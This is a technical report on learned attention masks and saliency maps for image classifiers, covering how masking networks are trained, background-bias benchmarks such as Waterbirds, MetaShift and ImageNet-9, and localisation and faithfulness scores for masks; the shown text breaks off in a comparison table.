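# Learned attention masks for finding what an image classifier uses and reducing its reliance on backgrounds

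## Image masks, saliency maps and the problem of backgrounds

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "fish". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which have millions of internal numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on labelled examples. Nobody specifies which parts of a picture the network should use, so a network that labels birds correctly may rely on the bill or on the lake behind the bird. A learned attention mask is a map, learned through training, that keeps some parts of an image and hides the rest from the classifier. Researchers use these masks to find the regions a classifier relies on and to stop it from recognising objects by their usual surroundings. They don't yet know how well masks show what a classifier uses, or whether training with masks raises accuracy when backgrounds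 change.

### Why training rewards the background

For each image x, a classifier with parameters θ outputs a probability for every label. A loss function ℓ turns that output into a penalty, which is small when the correct label y gets a high probability and large when it does not. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest average penalty over the n training images:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

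This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the baseline in most of the comparisons that follow. The search uses gradient descent, in which the computer calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

The formula doesn't refer to the object, so any feature that helps predict the label lowers the average. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that a model can improve its test score with any correlation that also holds in the test set. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) give the example of a network that may tell cows from camels by grass and sand, because backgrounds fill much of the picture and their features are often simpler to learn than an animal's shape. A correlation like this,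 which holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, is called a spurious correlation, and the feature is called a shortcut once a model relies on it.

An ordinary test does not expose shortcuts, since its images come from the same source as the training images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the group of test images where it did worst. The network had fitted every training image, including the few birds in the wrong habitat, so the training loss was close to zero and further training would have done little to correct the shortcut.

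Using the background is not always a mistake. Xiao and colleagues note that people use context too, and that a blurred or distorted object may be unrecognisable without it. Relying on the background becomes a problem when the usual link between object and background no longer holds. In this report, a shifted test set is one that breaks this link on purpose.

### Masks and saliency maps

A mask m assigns each position in the image a value from 0 (hide) to 1 (keep). In the simplest case, the classifier receives x ⊙ m, the image with every pixel multiplied by its mask value, so hidden regions turn black. A hard mask takes only the values 0 and 1, while a soft mask can also take values in between. A mask value of 0.1 dims a pattern without removing it, and a network can learn to scale the pattern back up.

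A saliency map scores how much each region of an image matters to a classifier's output. One method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Another, Grad-CAM, combines the feature maps of a late layer according to their influence on the chosen output. Grad-CAM maps are coarse. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, got a 7 by 7 grid of values from a ResNet-50 and had to stretch it over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Computing a saliency map does not change the prediction, but applying a mask can, because it changes the classifier's input. A learned mask can also serve as a saliency map, and researchers then score it for localisation (how well it coincides with the object) or faithfulness (how well it reflects what the classifier uses).

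The word "attention" has a second meaning in vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Every layer computes a weighted average over all the tokens for each token, using weights called attention weights. These come from the softmax function, which exponentiates a set of scores and divides each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and −3 for three patches give weights of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005, so the third patch still contributes slightly. Softmax never returns exactly zero for a finite score, so attention weights alone cannot completely hide any patch, and after several layers each token contains some information from the whole image.

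Adding −∞ to the scores of the unwanted patches before the softmax turns attention into a real mask. In the example, the weights become 0.731, 0.269 and exactly 0. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) does this in every layer, for attention both to and from each hidden token.

It also matters where the mask is applied. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes early masking from late masking, which this report calls input masking and feature masking. If h is the body of the network and g its final classifying layer, input masking computes g(h(x ⊙ m)) and feature masking computes g(h(x) ⊙ m′), where m′ is a shrunken copy of the mask. With feature masking, h has already processed the full image, so a feature located on the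 bird may contain information about the water around it.

### Three uses of a mask

The first use of masks is to explain a fixed classifier. The aim is to find a sufficient region, meaning one that preserves the classifier's prediction when the rest of the image is hidden. A search can look for this region, or a separate masking network can produce a mask for any image in one pass. A mask that keeps the entire image trivially passes this test, so the method must also favour small masks. The classifier's training data may also have contained no half-black images, so its response to one may be poor evidence of how it responds to ordinary photographs.

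A mask can also be used as a filter that stays in place at test time. A masking network, or selector, chooses regions of the image, and a second network, the predictor, learns to classify from those regions alone. If the mask is hard and applied to the input, the hidden pixels can affect the predictor's answer only through the selector, which receives the whole image and may produce masks whose shape carries information about the label.

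Finally, a map can serve as a target during training and then disappear. Petryk and colleagues took Grad-CAM maps from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, using prompts along the lines of "a photo of a bird". They then trained an ordinary classifier with an extra penalty on its input gradients wherever the CLIP map was low:

total loss = classification loss + λ · average of |∂y/∂x · (1 − A)|

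A is the CLIP map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At test time the classifier receives the whole image and CLIP is not used, so the background can still influence the answer. Masks can also help during training by providing new images. Roder and Schweighofer use them to cut out objects and paste them onto other backgrounds.

### How to train a mask of zeros and ones

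Gradient descent cannot train a hard mask directly. Suppose a masking network gives a patch a score s of 0.6, and the rule is to keep the patch (m = 1) if s exceeds 0.5 and to hide it (m = 0) otherwise. Raising s to 0.61 leaves m at 1, so the loss stays where it was. In the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m · ∂m/∂s · ∂s/∂θ,

the middle factor is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. The masking network gets no signal about which patches to drop.

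The straight-through trick computes the prediction with the hard mask but computes gradients as if the mask were soft. The simplest version replaces the middle factor with 1. If ∂L/∂m is 0.2 in the example, meaning that keeping the patch raises the loss, a step of size 1 on s lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 and the patch is removed. The gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one the network computes, because it estimates the effect of dimming a patch a little, while the hard mask can only keep the patch or remove it.

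Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole described in 2017, treats the choice as a random draw. Each option k (keep or hide, say) has a score aₖ. The method adds random noise gₖ = −log(−log u) to each score, with a separate u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes a softmax over (aₖ + gₖ)/τ. Picking the option with the highest aₖ + gₖ would select each option with exactly the probability given by a plain softmax of the scores. The softmax over the noisy scores is smooth, so gradients can pass through it to the scores. Lowering the temperature τ brings the result closer to all-or-nothing. If "keep" leads "hide" by 1 after the noise is added, its value is 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1.

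A weight of 0.99995 still leaves a small weight on the hidden option. Aniraj and colleagues therefore combine the two methods in their 2025 system. Gumbel-softmax pushes the soft map towards a clear choice, and a rounding step makes it binary for the prediction, while the gradients are computed from the soft version. As a result, training still has to process the whole image, and skipping hidden patches can save computation only after training.

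### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the most common benchmark for this problem, out of two existing collections. Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with an outline of each bird, and Places contains photographs of scenes. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird", cut each bird out along its outline, and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. In the test set each type appears equally often on land and on water. Roder and Schweighofer list the training counts, and *Discover and Cure* (2023) lists the test counts:

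| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The main score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. For example, a hypothetical classifier tested on 100 images per group might correctly classify 98 landbirds on land, 80 landbirds on water, 95 waterbirds on water and 55 waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy would be 55%, and its plain average would be 328 out of 400, or 82%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the training set (roughly 73%, 4%, 22% and 1%, in the same order), which would raise the average to about 96%. Roder and Schweighofer report the plain average. An average accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

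Baselines vary widely. Under plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% after long training, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large parameters, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% from a ResNet-50 with their own settings. A new method's results are therefore best compared with the baseline in the same paper.

Petryk and colleagues use a harsher version, Waterbirds-100%, in which every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Nothing in these images indicates that the bird, rather than the background, is the thing to classify. Roder and Schweighofer created the same situation by dropping the 240 images that broke this pattern from the ordinary training set, and ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Group DRO's fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, since it minimises the loss of the worst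 training group and the groups it is meant to protect were gone.

Two further tests keep all 200 species as labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced TravelingBirds, which pairs each species with its own randomly chosen category of Places scene in training. The test images shuffle these pairings, so the black-billed cuckoo, for instance, moves from forest paths to coffee shops. A classifier that has learned the scenes now gets evidence for the wrong species, which is worse than no evidence. A standard network mislabelled 62.7% of the test images.

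Waterbird200 is the later name for a test that Aniraj and colleagues introduced in 2023. The classifier trains on the original CUB photographs, with their natural backgrounds, and is tested on Waterbirds images, in which the birds are pasted onto other backgrounds, using species labels. No correlation is deliberately added to the training data, so any link between species and background comes from where the birds were photographed. One of their ordinary networks, a ConvNeXt-B with only its last layer trained, scored 88.0% on normal CUB test photographs and 66.0% on the pasted images.

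Scores on TravelingBirds and Waterbird200 are not comparable, even though the datasets share their species and their source of scenes, because they differ in their training images, the strength of the correlation between bird and background, and their test backgrounds. *AIM*, a method that learns masks inside the network, reports results on TravelingBirds, while Aniraj and colleagues report theirs on Waterbird200, so these results cannot be used to rank the two methods.

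### Cats and dogs in real photographs

Birds pasted onto new backgrounds have artificial edges and can appear to float in front of a forest. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) avoids these problems by using real photographs. It takes images from Visual Genome, where each image is tagged with the objects it contains, and sorts them by class and context into 12,868 sets, such as "cat with sink" or "dog with frisbee".

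In the split that matters for masking work, the training images show cats with sofas (231 images) or beds (380) and dogs with benches (145) or bikes (367). The test images show 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves, a context that doesn't appear in training. *Discover and Cure* gives these counts, and *HSFM* (2026) uses the same split. Shelves are indoor furniture, like sofas and beds, so the dogs tend to be the harder group. Worst-group accuracy here is the lower of the accuracies on cats and dogs, and both groups are small. At 80% accuracy on 259 dogs, the standard error from the choice of test images is about 2.5 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence on its own.

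Liang and Zou ran other cat-and-dog experiments under the name MetaShift, so a MetaShift score should be reported with the split used. In one experiment, every test image showed a dog with a shelf, and the objects pictured with dogs in training varied. ERM scored 84.4% when the training dogs appeared with cabinets and beds, 35.7% with benches and bikes, and 24.0% with boats and surfboards. Another experiment used indoor and outdoor scenes and varied the share of training images that broke the usual pairing of animal and scene.

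### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues' benchmark covers more kinds of object. They grouped part of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images per class. They used the GrabCut algorithm to separate objects from backgrounds, then recombined them. In the Mixed-Same version, each object appears on a background from another image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it is unrelated to the label. The Backgrounds Challenge is a public test built on these sets.

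The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. If a classifier scores 90% on Mixed-Same and 80% on Mixed-Rand, the gap is 10 percentage points. A classifier that scores 50% on both has a gap of zero despite its low accuracy, so the gap has to be read along with the two accuracies.

Mixed-Same controls for the damage done by cutting and pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Of the roughly 20-point drop from the original pictures to Mixed-Rand, only the 6.0-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is attributed to the loss of the background's class signal. This gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained networks of 2020, and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained on just the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer labels or more training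 images explained the difference between the two groups, but neither accounted for much of it.

Their other measurements also suggest that networks rely heavily on backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, a search could find at least one background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This figure describes the worst case, unlike the gap, which is an average. More accurate networks were better at classifying from backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

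### Current models

Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 scenes from which they had removed the original object, and ranked the pairings by how far apart the object's class and the scene's original class were. They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Every model's accuracy fell as the distance grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairings. When the scenes contained no pasted object, six representative models still named the removed object's class 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes.

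The distance measure comes from the weights of trained classifiers, so the result may be circular. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline with distances derived from several independently pretrained networks, but the curves had different shapes when the distances came from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words or from CLIP's text encoder. The steady decline therefore depends on measuring similarity roughly as an image classifier would. The effect of a growing mismatch also varied with the scene, with accuracy mostly falling on natural landscapes but rising on some backgrounds, more often those with human surroundings.

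Models that combine vision and language can take instructions, so a simple remedy to try is telling them to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer did this on Waterbirds with Qwen3-VL, without any training on the task, and its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%. Without the instruction, its accuracy was considerably lower. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, perhaps partly because the label "landbird" is rare in captions.

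## A masking network for a fixed classifier

Tests with swapped backgrounds measure how much a classifier depends on backgrounds in general, but they don't identify what it used in a particular photograph. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset where polar bears are the only class with snow, so a classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow. They trained a masking network to mark the part of any image that a fixed classifier needs to recognise a given class. The alternative at the time was to search for a new mask for every image.

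### One search per image

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, ran gradient descent on the mask itself. In what they call the deletion game, the search looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score of a class c collapse:

m* = argmin over m of λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(Φ(x; m))

Φ(x; m) is the image with the hidden part replaced by a constant colour, noise or a blurred copy of the image. f_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and λ sets the penalty for hiding a pixel. The goal of the preservation game is instead to keep as little of the image as possible while f_c stays high.

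Anyone can check such a mask by editing the picture. In one labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted the spoon instead of the jar, and manual edits confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of those they examined. In a picture of a truck, a saliency map from another method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850.

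The search is slow because every new image needs its own 300 steps, each of which runs the classifier on an altered image and computes gradients back through it. The search also overfits. Because it adjusts hundreds of mask values to a single image, it can find patterns that disrupt the classifier's output without removing any evidence. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi computed the mask on a coarse 28 by 28 grid, penalised differences between neighbouring values, and shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels at each step. Dabkowski and Gal object that masks smoothed this heavily are blurry and still fit one image instead of capturing how the classifier generally behaves.

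### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal define two regions that a mask could be trained to select. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that, on its own, allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

Dabkowski and Gal illustrate the difference with a photograph of several seals. The sufficient region is a small patch containing part of one seal's whiskered face. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier was over 90% confident that it showed a seal. The destroying region is much larger, because any seal left in the picture could still let the classifier recognise the class. Similarly, if a classifier can recognise a waterbird from either its bill or the lake in the background, the bill may be sufficient, but a destroying region has to cover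 both. They wanted a single mask that did well by both definitions.

### What to put in the hidden region

A classifier needs a complete image, so something has to fill the part the mask hides, and the fill can also be evidence for a class. Dabkowski and Gal call this introduced evidence. For instance, a plain green fill may suggest grass and so raise the scores of "giraffe" and other classes that often appear with grass.

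The mask can also introduce evidence through its own pattern. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Such a mask is an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change designed to fool a network, and it does not show where the cat is.

Their general form for the edited image E mixes the original X with an alternative image A:

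E = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M)

If A is a strongly blurred copy of X, the mask can only add blur, which makes fine adversarial patterns much harder to produce. But blur preserves broad areas of colour, so a seashore or a mountain range stays recognisable. Using a random colour with noise for A removes more of the original, though the picture looks less natural.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) place both 2017 methods in a family of 26 that explain a model by simulating the removal of features, and they treat how features are removed as a separate design choice. They argue that only one choice is consistent with the axioms of probability, which is to average the model's output over the plausible contents of the hidden part, given the visible part. For photographs, this requires a good image generator. It is also awkward for work on spurious correlations, because a plausible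 fill around a visible duck would often be water, which restores the background that the mask was meant to remove.

### The four-term objective

For an image X and a class c, Dabkowski and Gal look for the mask M with the lowest value of

L(M) = λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ · f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

The total variation (TV) penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours smooth masks over speckled ones. It also favours gradual edges, because a jump from 0 to 1 between two pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while a climb in ten steps of 0.1 adds only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

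AV is the average mask value, which keeps the region small.

The logarithmic term favors masks that preserve the class when only the selected region is visible, which is the condition for a sufficient region. It adds about 0.1 to the objective if the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

The last term inverts the mask to remove the selected region, then penalises any probability the classifier still gives the class. This enforces the condition for a destroying region. In the ImageNet experiments, λ₃ is 5 and the exponent λ₄ is 0.3, so lowering the leftover probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the objective by about 0.63. With an exponent of 1, the same change would reduce it by only 0.045, and training would put little pressure on the mask to remove the last traces of the object.

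### How the masking network works

Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce masks that minimise this objective across 250,000 ImageNet images, instead of using gradient descent to minimise it for each image separately. Once trained, the network needs no access to the classifier and makes more than a hundred masks per second. It is also less prone to overfitting than separate optimisation, because the same parameters have to serve every image and a trick that works on one image's pixels rarely works on another's. They accept that the network could in theory learn adversarial masks, but found that such masks are hard to learn in practice.

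The masking network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges it again, adding back fine detail from the shrinking half at each step. The shrinking half is a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with its parameters kept fixed. For a 224 by 224 image, the coarsest grid is 7 by 7. At this grid, a class selector multiplies the features x at each position by σ(x · C_s), where C_s is a learned list of numbers for class s and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This weakens features that don't match the class. The enlarging half then sharpens the mask's outline.

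At first, training always supplied the correct class, so the network learned to ignore the selector and mark the dominant object in every picture. Dabkowski and Gal then supplied a fake class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases. The best mask for a fake class is an empty one, and the network can produce it only by using the selector. After training, the selector "Irish setter" produced an empty mask for a picture without one, and the selector "desk" produced a mask that left out the cat in the picture.

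A possible drawback of this solution is that the classifier may still find evidence for fake labels that are wrong about the picture. If the classifier mistakes a vase for a bottle, the area penalty pushes the "bottle" mask towards zero, even though the explanation should show the vase.

The fill A is also chosen at random. Half the time it is a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise it is a random colour with noise. This keeps the network from relying on one kind of fill, and Dabkowski and Gal report that it greatly improved the masks.

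### The 2017 results

They tested how well the masks located objects in ImageNet images. They gave the masking network the correct class, kept mask values above 0.5, and drew the tightest box around them. They counted an error unless this box and a true box overlapped in more than half of the total area they covered. The error was 36.7% with a ResNet-50 as the classifier under study. VGG, a supervised system of the time trained on annotated boxes, had an error of 34.3%, so the masking network came close without training on any boxes.

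With GoogLeNet as the classifier, the masking network's localisation error was 36.9%, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's per-image masks. A centred box covering half of each image had an error of only 46.3%, because ImageNet photographs tend to have one large object in the middle. These figures are dated, as far stronger classifiers and localisation systems now exist. Localisation also differs from faithfulness. The next section covers this problem and a score that Dabkowski and Gal proposed for masks.

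The sharp outlines may also come partly from the masking network's own ResNet-50, which had learned to recognise ImageNet objects and could contribute knowledge that the classifier under study lacked. Dabkowski and Gal also trained a masking network from random parameters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, and again got clear masks. Good masks therefore don't require pretraining, but this experiment can't separate the masking network's knowledge from the classifier's on ImageNet. They left the masking network's biases for later study.

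### One mask for every class

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, built a successor for photographs that contain several kinds of object. Their masking network returns a separate mask for every class in a single pass. It is trained to push the classifier's probabilities for the hidden part towards equal values across all classes, rather than only to lower the correct class's probability. The area penalty includes an extra term for masks smaller than a minimum size or larger than a maximum.

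Stalder and colleagues tested whether each mask was specific to its class. On pictures containing cats, the VGG-16 classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8% without a mask, 60.6% through the cat mask and 6.3% through the dog mask. With masks trained on Dabkowski and Gal's objective, the probability was 72.6% through the cat mask and 59.2% through the dog mask, so the dog mask still left much of the cat visible. Stalder and colleagues had put that objective into their own network because the original design did not suit their classifiers, so the result compares the objectives more than the complete systems.

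Their network was also faster, taking 8 seconds for 210 images, while Extremal Perturbations took almost six hours. Extremal Perturbations, a 2019 successor to Fong and Vedaldi's search, fixes the mask's area as a percentage of the image and allows only very smooth masks, as *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) describes. Training the masking network took up to 12 hours, so on these figures it saves time overall after roughly 420 images.

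Some masks exposed shortcuts. The mask for "train" included the tracks, as did the maps from the other methods. Another mask marked a "bottle" in a picture without one, matching the mistake of the classifier, which had given "bottle" a probability of over 60%. But the mask for a horse extended onto some bars below it, while four other methods put most of the weight on the horse. Stalder and colleagues also concede that the masking network, which learns from the true labels, may sometimes detect objects better than the classifier it is meant to explain. Their fill is black, and a completely black image gets relatively high scores for all classes, so evidence introduced by the fill remains a problem.

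### Per-image masks in 2026

Per-image search is still in use. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced SEAMS in July 2026. It looks for a small soft mask that keeps a chosen output of a fixed network close to its original value. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal summaries of the image. Each pixel has a positive score u, and the mask is

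M = clip(α · u / mean(u), 0, 1)

where "clip" cuts off values above 1. The budget α is learned and costs something in the objective. Because the formula divides by the mean, raising one region's score lowers the mask everywhere else, and most values end up near 0 or 1.

In the main comparison, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and estimated the others from their neighbours. With the pixels chosen by SEAMS, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 gave the original class an average probability of 74.2%. The best competitor, a gradient-based method called DAVE, reached 56.4%, and Extremal Perturbations reached 23.7%. When the share of retained pixels varied over the whole range, SEAMS scored 80.2, below the 83.1 of Integrated Gradients, an older gradient method.

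A control experiment on a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, suggests caution about the 10% test. SEAMS masks preserved a probability of 58.8%, but a random 10% of the pixels still preserved 51.6%, because the fill can reconstruct much of the picture from an even sample. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) similarly notes that a mask trained pixel by pixel can hide an evenly spaced 80% of an image and leave accuracy intact without explaining the prediction. Its method chooses among whole regions of similar pixels instead.

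The benchmark version of SEAMS took 49 seconds per image, while DAVE took about one second. A version of SEAMS with a tenth of the steps took 4.9 seconds and did better on the 10% test, scoring 79.6% against the benchmark version's 73.1% on the same 100 images. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so fewer pixels have a useful ranking.

The results depend heavily on the fill. During the search, SEAMS fills the hidden part with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The distorted copy's share equals α, which ended up at about 0.017 for class probabilities on ViT-S/16, so the fill was nearly all blur. Trędowicz and colleagues then evaluated masks for ten images with two different fills:

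| Image | Class probability, grey fill | Class probability, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten images | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

They attribute the difference to the coarse context that blur preserves, and say that a mask should be called sufficient only in combination with the fill used. For the coucal, the selected pixels were far from enough on their own. The blurred remainder could have supplied the bird's overall shape, the colours of its surroundings, or both, and the comparison cannot show which. Anyone using such a mask to rule out reliance on the background would need to test it with a fill that also removes the background's colours.

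### Evidence outside the mask

A region can be sufficient for the prediction without containing everything the classifier uses. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to select one or a few, because those are enough to preserve the prediction. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches the same image for multiple minimal sets of regions, and often finds more than one. Each set keeps at least 90% of the original score when everything else is blurred. If one set covers a bird's head and another covers the water, a method that returns a single mask may show only the head.

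The choice also varies between classifiers. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that minimal sufficient sets of pixels differ in size and position between architectures, and that misclassified images tend to have larger ones. SEAMS masks from a transformer and a convolutional network overlapped by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while masks from repeated searches on the same network overlapped by about 0.6. A mask therefore describes one network and may be a poor guide to another with similar accuracy.

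COMET, which Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024) introduced in *Comprehensive Attribution*, tries to recover all the useful evidence. Its mask must meet two conditions. The selected part must carry as much information about the label as the whole image does (sufficiency), and the hidden part must carry none (completeness). A masking network selects the visible part, a predictor classifies it, and a third network, the detector, tries to classify what is left. The masking network's loss is

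predictor's loss on the visible part − a · detector's loss on the hidden part + b · area penalty

If a dog's head is visible and its body is hidden, the detector can still recognise the dog. The detector's loss is then low, which raises the masking network's loss until the mask includes the body. The detector first learns from complete images and then stays fixed. When it was trained on the hidden parts instead, it fitted noise and the masks got worse.

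On ImageNet-9, COMET scored 76.4 for pixel-by-pixel agreement with the objects' outlines, while Dabkowski and Gal's method scored 60.7. A test on synthetic plants is more informative because the class depends only on the colour of the flower or the stem, so the relevant part is known exactly. COMET scored 72.5 for overlap with that part, while Dabkowski and Gal's method scored 25.3. However, COMET trains its predictor together with the masking network, so its masks explain that new predictor rather than an existing classifier.

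Zhang and colleagues also assume that backgrounds contain only noise. This is doubtful for ImageNet-9, where Xiao and colleagues' networks classified images from backgrounds alone far better than chance. COMET's preliminary experiment also casts doubt on the assumption. A network fitted to backgrounds had a loss of 0.0080, not far above the 0.0027 for objects, so it predicted nearly every label with confidence, either from real cues or by memorising pictures. Taken literally, completeness would require the mask to include any background that helps to predict the label, so a mask that covers exactly the object would be incomplete.

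Vandenhirtz and Vogt raise the separate objection that COMET's soft masks still let the predictor use the dimmed regions. They argue for hard masks instead.

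## How masks are scored, and a controlled comparison on ImageNet

The simplest way to judge a mask is to look at it. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for computer vision, notes that many studies still do this, often alongside numerical scores. But people expect the mask to be on the object. If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the lake, the correct mask covers the water, but a mask that outlines the bird looks more accurate.

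In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector does not use the classifier or its training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

Numerical scores measure either localisation or faithfulness. Localisation scores compare the map with a box or outline people have drawn around the object. Faithfulness scores measure how the classifier responds when the image is altered. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both, and points out that nobody can annotate the evidence a model relies on, because that evidence is internal. A localisation score uses the object's position as a stand-in for that evidence, so even a faithful map will score poorly if the classifier relies on the surroundings.

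### Scores for localisation

Dabkowski and Gal scored their masks by localisation error, which counts an image as an error unless the mask's box and the true box share more than half of the total area they cover. Suppose the true box covers 20 squares of a grid and the mask's box covers 30, with 16 squares in common. Together they cover 34 squares, and 16/34 is 0.47, so the image counts as an error even though the mask's box contains 80% of the true one.

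The result also depends on how a soft mask is converted to a box. Dabkowski and Gal used a fixed threshold of 0.5. In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) instead used the mask's average value as the threshold and drew the box around only the largest connected piece. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) treats the threshold, the type of annotation and the choice of score as settings that can each affect an evaluation's outcome.

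The other scores are easiest to compare on a made-up picture with four patches: a bird's head, its body, water and sky. Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 when both the head and the water are visible, 0.5 when only one of them is, and 0.1 when neither is. The body and the sky make no difference. A faithful map might give the head 0.9, the water 0.8, the body 0.2 and the sky 0.1. A second map, which swaps the values of the water and the body, marks the whole bird but misdescribes what the classifier uses.

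*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) defines a hit in the pointing game as a map whose highest-valued pixel lies on the annotated object. Both maps score a hit here because both rank the head first. The energy version measures the share of the map's total value that falls on the object, which is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 for the faithful map and (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 for the whole-bird map.

Pixel average precision is computed by lowering a threshold on the map, so that the top pixel is selected, then the top two, and so on. At each step, precision is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels selected so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. In a small example, this is the average of the precision values at the steps where a new object pixel is added. The whole-bird map ranks the head and body first, so it scores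 1. The faithful map ranks the head first and the body third, at which point two of the three selected patches belong to the bird, so it scores (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

### Scores for faithfulness

The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels from the highest map value to the lowest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it as the area under the curve of the class score as pixels return. With a good map, the class score recovers quickly, so a higher insertion score is better. The deletion score comes from setting pixels to zero in the same order, and lower is better.

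When insertion follows the faithful map, restoring the head raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and restoring the water then raises it to 0.9, where it stays. The area under this curve is 0.70. With the whole-bird map, the probability stays at 0.5 while the body is restored, and the area is 0.60.

| Score | Faithful map (head and water) | Whole-bird map (head and body) | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
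| Pointing game | hit | hit | localisation |
| Energy pointing game | 0.55 | 0.85 | localisation |
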